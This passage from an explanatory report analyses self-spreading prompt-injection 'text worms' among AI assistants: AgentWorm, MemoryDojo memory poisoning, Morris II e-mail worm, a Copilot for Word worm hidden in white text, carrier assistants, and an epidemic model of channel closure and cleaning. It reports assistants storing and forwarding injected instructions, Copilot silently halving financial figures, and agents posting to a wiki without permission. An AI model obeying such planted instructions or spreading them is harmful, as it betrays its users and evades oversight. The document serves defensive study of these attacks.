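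On isolated test systems connected to Slack and Telegram, the worm infected a chain of three assistants on each program and a chain that crossed from one program to another. Nobody had to do anything after the first message. When the researchers switched off messaging on Framework A, the payload could no longer spread, but the assistant still stored it.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it can't reliably show how often. The paper reports 100% compliance for the two models it tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but doesn't say how many trials that covers. Both models are older than those in the AgentWorm and "Mind Viruses" experiments.

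One of its findings also seems to conflict with the SOUL.md result. The paper reports that models obeyed payloads in task files, which arrive as part of the user's request, more often than payloads in identity and policy files, which are in the system prompt. It suggests this happens because models learn to treat the user's words as direct orders and because they give more weight to text near the end of the prompt. However, it rates compliance only as "high" and "lower", without figures.

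The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a file that the program always loaded with files that the assistant might never open, while *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* compared places whose contents reached the model. Automatic loading clearly helps a worm. It is uncertain whether a task file is worse than an identity file when the program loads both, so a defender should probably check both.

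### Searchable memory

Many assistants keep more notes than a model can read at once. They keep these notes in a searchable store, and before each task the program retrieves the entries that seem relevant. A payload in such a store reaches the model again only when a search finds it.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how often this happens in five open-source memory systems. They added harmful instructions to one tool result in an assistant's first session, such as the text of an e-mail it had opened. The assistant then carried on with ordinary office, travel, banking and chat tasks, each in a fresh session. The attacker did nothing more, so the instructions could influence later tasks only through memory. These are the results for the model GPT-5.6 Luna with simple, untuned instructions:

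| Memory system | Stored at least part of the instructions | Later tasks in which a search returned them | Later tasks in which the assistant followed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% |

Four of the systems stored the instructions almost every time. Mem0 did so less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and drops the rest. Graphiti's low retrieval rate has a different cause. In one banking run, it saved the instructions word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left them out. Such a store may still hold the instructions even when its owner searches for them and finds nothing.

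Even when a search returned the instructions, the assistant usually didn't follow them. But when the researchers used another model to tune the instructions' wording for each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose to 46% on Letta and 44% on A-MEM.

The instructions also multiplied inside the store. When an assistant retrieved and acted on them, it saved a record of that session, which could contain them again. On A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals that returned the harmful text included a later copy, with or without the original entry. On Graphiti, the share was about 18%. With tuned wording, these shares rose to 63% and 37%. The researchers had deliberately left retrieved text out of the session records, so the copies came from what the assistant said and did. Deleting the original entry would leave these copies in place.

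Over longer runs of up to 60 sessions, the instructions gradually lost influence on four of the five systems. On the fifth, Letta, assistants still followed the instructions in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Letta keeps a small core memory that the assistant sees in every session, much like a startup file.

Every system retrieved the instructions less often when Yang and colleagues first filled its store with around 50 harmless conversations, which competed with the instructions for retrieval. On Letta, retrieval dropped from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and the assistant never followed the instructions. Memora's assistants followed them in 5% of tasks, but 45% of runs still had at least one such task. One task may be enough to spread a worm if it involves posting to a busy channel.

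None of this reliably removes the infection. *Zombie Agents* (2026) likewise found that cutting old text, summarising it and ranking it by relevance do not reliably remove malicious instructions from memory. Owners could make their assistants save less and retrieve less often, but according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving a lot and retrieving often are the settings that most help an assistant with long jobs, even though they also give attackers more opportunities.

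### Carriers

An assistant with a stored payload may do nothing visibly harmful. AgentWorm's harmful instructions and its rule for spreading are separate entries in AGENTS.md, so a model can reject the harmful instructions but still follow the rule for spreading, which makes the assistant a carrier.

Kimi-K2.5 carried out the harmful part in 48% of trials and passed the payload on in 55%. The gap between these rates understates the number of carriers, meaning assistants that spread the payload without carrying out the harmful part, because some assistants did the reverse. Only 40% of trials passed all the checks. If an assistant had to have the payload in its file before it could spread it, about 15% of all trials ended with a carrier, which is more than a quarter of the trials in which the assistant spread the worm.

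Security settings can produce carriers too. In further trials on four of the models, Zhang and colleagues either limited the assistant to a few harmless commands or blocked commands altogether. The harmful part of the payload never ran, but the assistants still stored it in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restrictions. OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool, so blocking commands doesn't protect AGENTS.md.

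The infection rate in those trials was zero by AgentWorm's strict definition, even though most of the assistants were spreading the worm. Their owners would have had little reason to check for it, since no strange command had run and the computer was working normally. If an owner later lifted the restriction for another task, the stored instructions could run at the start of the next session.

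## Other routes: e-mail, documents and add-ons

Anna's assistant reads the street's group chat, answers her e-mail and helps her write documents, and OpenClaw loads the same AGENTS.md for all these jobs. A payload that arrived through the chat is therefore among the assistant's instructions when it replies to a colleague in another city. AgentWorm's rule for spreading covered only group chats, but a rule that also covered e-mail could send the payload to people outside the street chat.

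Many assistants use several channels. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a group of OpenClaw assistants that had e-mail accounts and talked on Discord. The assistants answered routine e-mail themselves and told their owners on Discord about anything suspicious. Such warnings are sensible, but some of the Discord servers had other assistants in them. An assistant that quoted a suspicious e-mail there could deliver the payload to the others.

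Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, has had flaws that let text cross in this way. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes two that the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found in 2026. In one, a malicious web page could get Copilot to save an unwanted memory, which then persisted across the user's web and work sessions until someone deleted it. In the other, hidden instructions in an outside e-mail could make Copilot put internal material into a reply to the attacker. Neither attack copied itself. Microsoft fixed the memory flaw for all customers, but its e-mail fix works only if an organisation switches on a setting that flags external senders.

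### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a text worm for e-mail assistants two years before AgentWorm. They named it Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm, which disabled a tenth of the internet, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. The models they used are now old, but the worm's design shows how one can spread without using a startup file.

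The e-mail assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It saves each message in a searchable store, much like the memory systems in MemoryDojo, and retrieves the closest matches as background whenever the user writes something. The attacker's message goes into the store like any other. When a search later returns it, the model follows the message's instructions and writes the payload into the draft. The user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant saves it, and the cycle repeats. The attacker only has to send one e-mail, and doesn't need to know which model or search method the assistant uses.

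Cohen and colleagues split the payload into three parts: *j* gets the model to obey, *r* tells it to copy the payload, and *m* describes the harmful task. A prompt replicates itself in a model *G* if

*G*(*a* ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *b*) → *a*′ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *p* ‖ *b*′,

where ‖ joins two pieces of text, *a*, *b*, *a*′ and *b*′ are harmless text, and *p* is the result of the harmful task. The three parts *j*, *r* and *m* come out unchanged, so the output can serve as the next assistant's input. Only *p* is new each time. In the main experiment, it consisted of private details from the latest victim's mailbox.

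The researchers wrote their own e-mail program instead of testing a commercial product, because they did not want to release a worm. They loaded it with 2,000 real e-mails, 100 for each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and added the poisoned message to every mailbox. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 1,000 replies, expanded 1,000 short drafts and wrote 1,000 new e-mails from subject lines. When the model received 20 e-mails as background, the worm completed its cycle in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. The worm did worse with subject lines, which gave the search for background e-mails less to match.

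The search was the weakest step. How often it returned the poisoned message depended on how closely the message's opening matched the employee's other mail. Even when the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it found the worst-matching version only 20% of the time, compared with 77% for the best. Even 20% may be too high for real mailboxes. Each test mailbox held about 100 e-mails, while many people keep thousands, all of which would compete with the poisoned one. Harmless conversations had the same effect in the MemoryDojo experiments.

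Once the search had found the message, the worm copied itself reliably. Cohen and colleagues ran 50 chains of 20 hops, putting the poisoned message directly into the model's background material. Until about the 11th hop, more than 90% of outputs contained both an exact copy of the payload and some private data. By the 20th hop, the worm succeeded 40% to 80% of the time, depending on how many other e-mails the model had received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept copying the payload around 100% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. A later Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, was immune in the "Mind Viruses" experiments. The payloads were too different for this result to show how much the models had improved, but it is a good reason not to apply the Morris II figures to current assistants.

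The worm was of little use for stealing data. The model wrote the e-mails, but the program decided who received them, so the private details went to the victims' own correspondents rather than to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the purpose of such an attack as embarrassing people. Some of the details were also wrong. Even when the model had only ten e-mails as background, about a quarter of the e-mail addresses in its output did not appear in them.

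Morris II is often called a "zero-click" worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this means the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The program still has to store the message, retrieve it and give it to the model automatically. A user who reads each draft before sending it may also notice the payload. Cohen and colleagues accept that the leaked details would be visible to the user even if the attacker hid the instructions.

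They also built a detector, called the Virtual Donkey, that compares each draft with the e-mails the model had read. A draft that repeats a long passage from one of them may contain a worm. In their main test, the detector caught every copy and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts. It was less accurate on a different collection of e-mails, and the researchers did not test it against attackers trying to evade it. It would probably have more trouble with the ideological payloads in "Mind Viruses", which changed their wording at every hop.

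*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on Falcon3, an open model released after the original experiments began. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a version of the work presented at a security conference, renamed the worm RAGworm and reported that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. If one in five e-mails succeeds, infecting 20 clients would take about 100 e-mails to a fairly wide range of people. A busy office worker might send that many, but someone who mostly writes to the same few colleagues would infect far fewer clients. The researchers had also made a variant of the worm in which the assistant forwards a picture that carries the instructions. A filter that reads only text would miss these instructions.

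### Hidden text in Word documents

Måløy's third finding, reported in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), was a text worm in Copilot for Word. Copilot could copy an attacker's instructions from a source document into a new document, which could then infect others.

He gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website without knowing that someone has hidden instructions in the file. The employee asks Copilot to draft a financial report using the analysis as a source. Copilot treats the hidden instructions as part of the request, so it changes figures in the report and copies the instructions into it. Later, a colleague uses the report as a source for another one, and the same thing happens again without the website or the original file being involved.

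In Måløy's test, Copilot halved every financial figure and added the full payload in small white text, without telling the user about either change. The text is hard for people to see on a white page, but Word removes colour and font size before sending it to the model, so the model reads it like any other text. Måløy then removed the original file and gave Copilot only the infected first-quarter report. Copilot again halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and added the payload.

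The user doesn't have to choose the infected file. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) explains that Copilot can search a user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material. In one of Måløy's tests, Copilot found and used the malicious market analysis even though it was outside the folder that held the other sources.

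This worm spreads more slowly than AgentWorm because each hop needs someone to draft or edit a document with Copilot and include an infected source. If the only infected file is a quarterly report, the next hop might be three months away. But the payload can persist in ordinary company documents without a place in Copilot's memory. People keep these documents for years and e-mail them to each other, so the same file both stores and spreads the payload. Investigators would also struggle to find the source, because the infected document is a genuine report written by a colleague.

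Måløy gave Microsoft the details long before he published them. Microsoft tried two fixes:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases the first fix as part of a new editing mode |
| 9 April | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works but a new version does |
| 14 July | As a second fix, Microsoft upgrades Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5 |
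| 15 July | Måløy repeats the attack on GPT-5.6, the newest model available |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes his account, with the attack still working |

Måløy had planned to publish after 90 days but extended the wait twice, to 144 days. He withheld the wording of the payload. He argues that organisations can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and that keeping quiet would not have made them safer.

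The first fix failed because it blocked only one version of the text, so the method still worked. The second relied on a newer model being harder to fool, but the attack worked the next day on an even newer model. Neither fix stopped Copilot from reading the user's request and the source documents together.

Microsoft worked with Måløy throughout, and he thanks its teams. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft says it has classifiers (programs that sort text into safe and suspicious) to help block high-risk instructions, though these may not be available everywhere in Copilot. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether those classifiers detect this payload. The Hacker News found no security advisory for the flaw and no entry in the public databases of known vulnerabilities. No later fix appears to have been announced.

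Måløy doubts that a filter could solve the problem, because a model has to read a document to judge whether it is dangerous, and by then the document may already have influenced the model. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." This is a good argument against using one language model to guard another, but it doesn't rule out simpler checks. An ordinary program could flag white text on a white page without interpreting the text. That would stop the version Måløy tested, though an attacker could put the instructions in visible text in a long appendix.

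He advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, check source files before using Copilot and review what it produces. But customers won't see the hidden text in a document unless they remove the formatting first. They should also compare the figures with the original data, because a halved number can look plausible.

### Code and add-ons

Programmers share code in repositories, which store a project's files. A coding assistant reads and writes these files, so a repository can carry a payload much as a Word document can. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a demonstration called AgentHopper, which stored its payload in repositories and used them to spread it among coding assistants. The paper compares prompt injection attacks by how many stages of a conventional malware attack they complete. Two of its three AI worms completed five stages, and worms as a group covered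 more stages than any other category, though three cases are too few to generalize from.

A payload can also spread beyond its original channel through skills. If an infected assistant recommends a skill in a chat, as in the AgentWorm trials, other people can find the same skill on ClawHub without joining that chat. The chat's administrator can delete the recommendation but can't remove the skill from ClawHub.

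### Bad practices among live assistants

In the *Agents of Chaos* study in February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to find weaknesses in a group of OpenClaw assistants, four of which ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each assistant had its own virtual machine. The researchers talked to the assistants, impersonated people and planted instructions in outside material. Shapira and colleagues list "cross-agent propagation of unsafe practices" among the failures they observed.

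This shows that assistants can pick up unsafe behaviour from one another in a fairly realistic setting, with several people and assistants using the same channels. But that isn't enough to make a worm. An assistant could adopt a bad practice without storing the text that described it, and could keep using it without telling a third assistant. The practice would then spread only when an assistant happened to mention it or a person asked about it.

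People also started most of what the assistants did. OpenClaw can wake an assistant every 30 minutes to check a list of tasks, but Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their assistants used this to act independently. Even when told to work autonomously, they tended to ask for instructions. A worm would spread slowly among assistants like these unless people kept giving them tasks. However, when the researchers told one assistant to check its e-mail and respond where appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered. An infected assistant that did this would give the payload several chances to infect the same recipient.

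The researchers were looking for individual examples of such failures, not measuring how often they happen. They gave the assistants more freedom than OpenClaw's default settings allow and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an assistant directly. Many owners probably ignore that advice too, but the results are better evidence of what can happen in a badly protected group than of what happens in the average installation.

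### Attacks and accidents outside experiments

By late 2026, no outbreak of a text worm among assistants in ordinary use appears to have been confirmed. Måløy's disclosure reports no attacks on real Copilot users, and "Mind Viruses" reports attempts on Moltbook but no convincing case of a worm spreading there.

Companies already plant text in other people's assistants. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, hidden instructions tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. A text worm depends on the same storage step, and Microsoft says that free tools make planting such text very easy. Microsoft reports no sign that the planted text spreads from there to other people's assistants, and a company has little need for that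 if its own web page already reaches the customers it wants.

Criminals have also built AI agents that attack computers, but these are not text worms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes one that the security company Symantec captured that summer. Its instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords and reinfecting machines it had already compromised. To plan its attacks, it used AI models that strangers had left exposed on the internet, so someone else paid for the computing. Symantec caught it with a honeypot, a fake AI service set up to attract attackers, which recorded the instructions but did not run the attacker's tools. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* calls the campaign "rather widespread" but notes that Symantec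 gives no number of attackers or victims.

Google and its security firm Mandiant found another case. *Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI* (Báo Hà Tĩnh, 2026), a Vietnamese news report, calls it the first real cyberattack run entirely by AI. The system compared software before and after a security update to find the flaw it fixed, then attacked computers without the update. Most of its targets were French media, education and entertainment websites. The report doesn't say that the system copied itself.

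In at least one accident, agents communicated through a public channel. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a public wiki without permission, according to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report.

Other incidents may never have become public. Nicolas Papernot, who led the University of Toronto team that built a worm with its own AI model, wants security incident reporting to be mandatory. In an AFP interview published by The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), he complained that outsiders learn only what AI developers choose to release. Text worms can also go unreported because an owner who finds a strange paragraph in a startup file may simply delete it.

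Lemmer-Webber (2026) expected an outbreak by now. On 5 March, in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, she predicted that the first worm would begin in an open-source project that uses AI to write or review code. It would then use the login details on a developer's machine to spread to other projects, changing its methods from one attack to the next. Just before this, an attacker had used a compromised coding package, Cline, to install OpenClaw on about 4,000 machines, apparently without giving it anything to do.

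No confirmed case seems to match her prediction so far. "Months away" is too vague to be clearly wrong after less than a year, and AgentHopper had already shown that a payload could spread through code repositories. The worm she describes would use stolen login details, so it would be partly a conventional attack on software packages. If one had happened, news reports might not have called it an AI worm.

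## Why closing the channel may leave assistants infected

If a text worm broke out in Anna and Ben's street chat, the administrator's quickest response would be *channel closure*, which means switching off a channel so that no assistant can read or post there. Closure takes effect at once, doesn't require action from forty separate owners, and stops even the reworded copies that a filter would miss. An assistant that hasn't yet read the payload can no longer get it from the chat.

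Closing the channel deletes nothing from the owners' machines. OpenClaw will still load the payload in Anna's AGENTS.md tomorrow morning, and the harmful part can keep running because it doesn't depend on the chat.

The rule for spreading doesn't expire either. When the administrator reopens the chat a week later, Anna's assistant can attach the payload to its first ordinary reply and restart the outbreak without any help from the attacker. If the chat reopens with its history intact, an assistant that reads the old messages may also find the original payload.

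Closing one channel also leaves the others open, including Anna's e-mail and documents. Tran (2026) gives the same warning in *Lessons from Moltbook* about assistants that pick up malicious instructions on Moltbook. Moltbook isn't the only site of its kind. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) mentions a directory of more than 50 active sites for agents, including forums, job networks and games. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that agents had also found channels nobody planned, even though their developers believed the agents were isolated.

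Closing the channel can even make infected assistants harder to find. An infected assistant is visible while the chat is open because it posts the payload. After the chat closes, it looks just like a healthy assistant, and its owner has less reason to check AGENTS.md. Tran also cites reports of injections on Moltbook that assistants stored and that took effect only later. An assistant with one of these might first show symptoms after the channel had closed, when few people would connect them to the channel.

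### When closure is enough

Closing the channel would be enough to end an outbreak if assistants kept no memory files, skills, scheduled tasks, searchable stores or anything else between sessions. The payload would then disappear with the conversation it arrived in. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by running OpenClaw's tools in a sandbox that discarded all file changes at the end of the session, and the payload never reached any assistant's real AGENTS.md. The channel would only have to stay closed until the last infected session ended, and the administrator would have to delete the old messages before reopening it. However, few people would want an assistant that kept nothing between sessions.

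Closing the channel would also be enough to stop the spread, for as long as it stayed closed, if the assistants had no other way to reach one another. AgentWorm's test network, which had a single relay, was like this, and a company might build a similar system for a team of agents that work on one job. The company could keep the channel closed until someone had cleaned every assistant, though the infected assistants could still harm their owners in the meantime. In a street chat, the administrator cannot know whether the assistants have other ways to reach one another, because only Anna knows what else her assistant is connected to.

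In the third case, the payload depends on a server. If a worm spreads by web link and the hosting company removes the page during the closure, the infected assistants will have only a dead link to pass on when the channel reopens. They may still have harmful instructions in AGENTS.md, and any of these that run on the owner's computer will keep running. The stored text becomes inert only if the harmful part also comes from a server and someone takes that server down, and it stays inert only while the server is down.

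ClawHub could stop the skill route in the same way by removing the package, but direct text has no such weak point.

A typical OpenClaw installation meets none of these conditions against a direct-text worm, because it keeps its files and can connect to dozens of platforms, and the payload needs no server. For such an assistant, closing the channel is only a pause, and its value depends on what happens to the infected assistants before the channel reopens.

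### A model of an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues used a standard model from epidemiology, called SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible), to estimate how far AgentWorm could spread among 40,000 assistants, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. In the model, each assistant is either susceptible or infected. An infected assistant becomes susceptible again when its owner cleans it, so it can be reinfected.

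The model counts time in cycles of contact and uses three quantities:

- *k* is the number of other assistants that each assistant is in contact with per cycle.
- *p* is the probability that contact with an infected assistant infects a susceptible one.
- *g* is the *cleaning rate*, the share of infected assistants restored to a clean state in each cycle.

At the start of an outbreak, almost every contact is with a susceptible assistant. One infected assistant therefore produces *kp* new infections in a cycle, and the number infected grows by a factor of 1 + *kp*. Cleaning then leaves a share 1 − *g* of them. The outbreak grows if

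(1 + *kp*)(1 − *g*) > 1.

Growth slows as the worm runs out of susceptible assistants, because more and more contacts are with assistants that already have it. To describe this, the paper converts the two factors into continuous rates, *b* = ln(1 + *kp*) for infection and *c* = −ln(1 − *g*) for cleaning, where ln is the natural logarithm. If *i* is the infected share of all assistants, it changes at the rate

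*b* *i*(1 − *i*) − *c* *i*.

The first term is new infections and the second is cleaning. They balance when the infected share reaches

*i*\* = 1 − *c*/*b* = 1 − [−ln(1 − *g*)] / ln(1 + *kp*).

This is the equilibrium share. Individual assistants still catch the worm and lose it, but the total number infected stays the same. If the formula gives zero or less, the outbreak dies out.

The paper assumes five contacts per cycle. It sets *p* to the worm's overall success rate against each model in the AgentWorm trials, which was 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. The basic cleaning rate of 5% is meant to represent owners who check their assistants only occasionally. For Kimi-K2.5, *kp* is therefore 2, *b* is about 1.10 and *c* is about 0.05, so the equilibrium share is 95%. About 38,000 of the 40,000 assistants would be infected at any time.

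### Fewer contacts, a closed channel or more cleaning

The same formula gives the effect of changing one quantity and leaving the others alone.

| Change to the starting case | Equilibrium share infected | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 5, *p* = 0.40, *g* = 0.05) | 95% | Paper |
| Halve contacts to 2.5 per cycle | 93% | Own arithmetic |
| Cut contacts to 1 per cycle | 85% | Own arithmetic |
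| Double cleaning to 10% | 90% | Own arithmetic |
| Raise cleaning to 50% | 37% | Paper |
| Raise cleaning to 70% | 0% | Own arithmetic |
| Reduce *p* to 0.01 | 0% | Own arithmetic |

The calculations in the rest of this part are also own arithmetic from the paper's formula.

When 95% of assistants have the worm, halving contacts does little because most of the lost contacts would have been with assistants that were already infected. A newly cleaned assistant would catch the worm again after about one and a half cycles, compared with about one in the starting case. Slowing a channel down does delay the spread early on. Starting from a single infected assistant, the worm would reach half the population after about 17 cycles with two and a half contacts, compared with about 10 with five.

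Fully closing the channel, with no other route open, reduces contacts to zero, so new infections stop. Cleaning then removes 5% of the remaining infections in each cycle, which leaves about 60% (0.95<sup>10</sup>) after 10 cycles. If the channel then reopens and nothing else has changed, the infected share climbs back above 90% in less than three cycles.

Even a much longer closure of 100 cycles would leave about 230 of the original 38,000 assistants infected, and the worm would be back above 90% about eight cycles after reopening. A small outbreak nearly triples in each open cycle but shrinks by only 5% in each closed one, so one open cycle undoes about 20 closed ones. The channel would have to stay closed for more than 200 cycles before the expected number of infected assistants fell below one.

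Those figures assume that owners clean assistants no faster while the channel is closed. If they cleaned half of the infected assistants in each cycle, about 37 would still be infected after 10 cycles of closure, and the expected number would fall below one after 16 cycles. Closing the channel helps mainly because cleaned assistants can't catch the worm again until it reopens, so each repair reduces the number infected.

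The number of assistants left infected also depends on when the administrator closes the channel. If the worm starts with one assistant, closing the channel after three cycles would leave about 23 infected. Closing it after six would leave about 530, and after nine about 9,400. An administrator who acts early still has to get those 23 cleaned, but a few people could do that in an afternoon if they knew whose assistants were infected.

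Reducing *p* can end the outbreak without closing the channel. At a cleaning rate of 5%, though, *p* has to fall from 0.40 to just over 0.01, because an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. In that time an assistant makes about 100 contacts, so the worm can sustain itself if roughly one contact in a hundred succeeds. Even at exactly 0.01, the number of infected assistants would take about 280 cycles to halve once it was small. Warnings in an assistant's instructions can lower *p*. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that payloads without a clear and central instruction to spread died out, so a warning against such instructions can be fairly specific.

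A model can resist more than 96% of attacks and still not be safe from a worm if nobody cleans infected assistants. If *p* were 0.038, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the stronger injections in OpenAI's tests, about 71% of assistants would be infected at equilibrium with a cleaning rate of 5%. Owners would need to clean more than 16% of infected assistants per cycle to end the outbreak, though the real threshold would probably be lower because following an injection once isn't enough to spread a worm.

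### Whether cleaning alone can work

Zhang and colleagues tested cleaning rates of 5% and 50%. At 5%, the equilibrium share of infected assistants was between 95% and 97% for the models they tested, and at 50% it was between 37% and 58%. They conclude that "cleanup frequency alone cannot prevent ecosystem-scale compromise" and argue that only a change that stops the payload from being stored can reliably contain the worm.

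Their own formula doesn't support such a general claim. The condition for growth can be rearranged to give the cleaning rate at which an outbreak dies out:

*g* > *kp*/(1 + *kp*).

With five contacts per cycle, the AgentWorm success rates give these thresholds, again by own arithmetic:

| Model | Success rate used for *p* | Cleaning rate needed to end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | more than 67% |
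| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | more than 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | more than 80% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | more than 81% |

All of these are above the 50% that the researchers called an extreme assumption, so the worm survived in their main projection. Cleaning ends the outbreak in another of the paper's cases, which assumes one contact per cycle, the average success rate of 63%, and half of the infected assistants cleaned each time. The threshold in that case is 39%. With two contacts, it rises to 56% and the outbreak persists.

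The practical warning is still reasonable. To end an outbreak among Kimi-K2.5 assistants while the channel stays open, owners would have to find and repair two thirds of the infected assistants in every cycle. If a cycle lasts a few hours, no group of volunteers in a neighborhood group chat could manage that. A company that can automatically restore all its assistants every night might manage it if the assistants contact each other only a few times a day.

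Part of the trouble is that the paper labels *kp* as *R*<sub>0</sub>, the usual name for the total number of infections one case causes, and says that any value above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. But *kp* counts only the infections from a single cycle and ignores cleaning. An outbreak with a *kp* of 2 dies out at a cleaning rate of 70%, while one with a *kp* of 0.63 persists at a rate of 5%. The paper gives a correct threshold elsewhere, by comparing the infection rate *b* with the cleaning rate *c*.

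### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that every assistant is equally likely to meet every other, which is false of real channels. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) mapped who commented on whose posts among 22,620 agents on Moltbook. Over roughly ten days, an agent commented on posts by about three others on average, and four accounts wrote almost a third of the comments. A payload in one of those four could have reached a large part of the site in a day, while many other agents might never have come across it. In a network like this, the equilibrium share would probably be lower than 95%, but a worm could survive among a few very busy assistants even when the average contact rate looks safe.

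Comments are an imperfect measure of contact because an agent can read a post without replying. Five contacts per cycle could be far too low for a forum like Moltbook, where one post may reach thousands of assistants, and far too high for a family chat.

The infection probability is just as uncertain. The model counts up to three whole conversations with a target as one contact and allows five such contacts per cycle. Kimi-K2.5's success rate after one attempt was 22%. If the model uses 22% instead of 40%, the equilibrium share of infected assistants is still 93%, but the cleaning rate needed to end the outbreak drops from 67% to 52%.

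Long conversations also seem to be rare on a site like Moltbook. Li found that about 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, and that when one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on one of the first's posts about 1% of the time. An infected assistant there would usually have one chance to post its message. The "Mind Viruses" payloads spread poorly through public posts in the local imitation of the site.

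Some errors instead make containment look easier than it is. The 40% figure leaves out carriers, which post the payload without running its commands. Kimi-K2.5 passed the payload on in 55% of trials, and using that figure raises the cleaning threshold to 73%. Owners are also less likely to clean carriers. An average cleaning rate of 50% might be 80% for assistants that run strange commands and close to zero for carriers.

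The model also assumes that the tenth copy is as infectious as the first. After ten cycles with five contacts and a *p* of 0.40, a typical copy would have made six or seven hops. AgentWorm's chains stopped at five hops by design, and direct text lasted only three on average. A direct-text worm might fade before it reached most of the 40,000 assistants. Links and skills wouldn't fade this way, and neither would some of the "Mind Viruses" payloads, which survived 20 hops.

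Perhaps the most pessimistic assumption is that a cleaned assistant is as vulnerable as before. An owner who has just found a worm in AGENTS.md will probably change something, such as the model or the permissions. If the change makes the assistant immune, it can no longer take part in the outbreak. Deleting the payload but keeping the same settings does not make it immune. In this model, the share of assistants that must become immune to stop the worm equals the equilibrium share, so more frequent cleaning lowers it, from 95% at a cleaning rate of 5% to 37% at a rate of 50%.

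Cleaning also depends on owners, so it doesn't happen to assistants one at a time and at random. Li cites the security firm Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people ran Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. An owner might clean all 88 in an evening or, having lost interest, leave them all infected. Owners also abandon assistants. Of 629 agents that appeared to run automatically in the site's first days, 474 posted nothing in the following period. An abandoned assistant that no longer runs can't spread a worm, but the model doesn't account for this.

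The model is too simple to predict how many OpenClaw installations a real worm would infect, so its percentages are best used for comparison. The slow decline in infections during a closure and their quick return afterwards are more reliable, because they require only that infected assistants keep the payload and that an open channel spreads it faster than owners remove it.

### Moltbook's shutdown

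Moltbook is the nearest thing to a real test of closing a channel, because the whole site went offline within a week of its launch in late January 2026. The cause was a security hole, not a worm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that Wiz had found the site's main database open to anyone with a key visible in the website's code. An attacker could have used the key to impersonate popular agents and rewrite their posts. When the site came back on 3 February, every agent's login token was invalid, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

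Li used the shutdown to study which agents were acting on their own. Moltbook's skill instructed an OpenClaw assistant to check the site at intervals of at least four hours, so an assistant acting on its own should post fairly regularly. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. A result below 0.5 suggested an automatic schedule, and one above 1 suggested a person was stepping in.

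Agents with irregular timing came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. Li compares this with 36.9% of agents overall, but that baseline comes from an earlier version of the paper, which used ten days of data and counted agents with as few as three posts. In the later version, which covers two weeks and requires at least five posts, the overall share is 54.8%. The difference is still large, and it makes sense because somebody had to notice that the site was back and enter a new token.

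Between 3 and 6 February, 47.9% of active agents appeared to be automatic, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li says automatic agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. That explanation contradicts the account of the first six hours, although both sets of figures could be right if people reconnected their agents and then left them to run.

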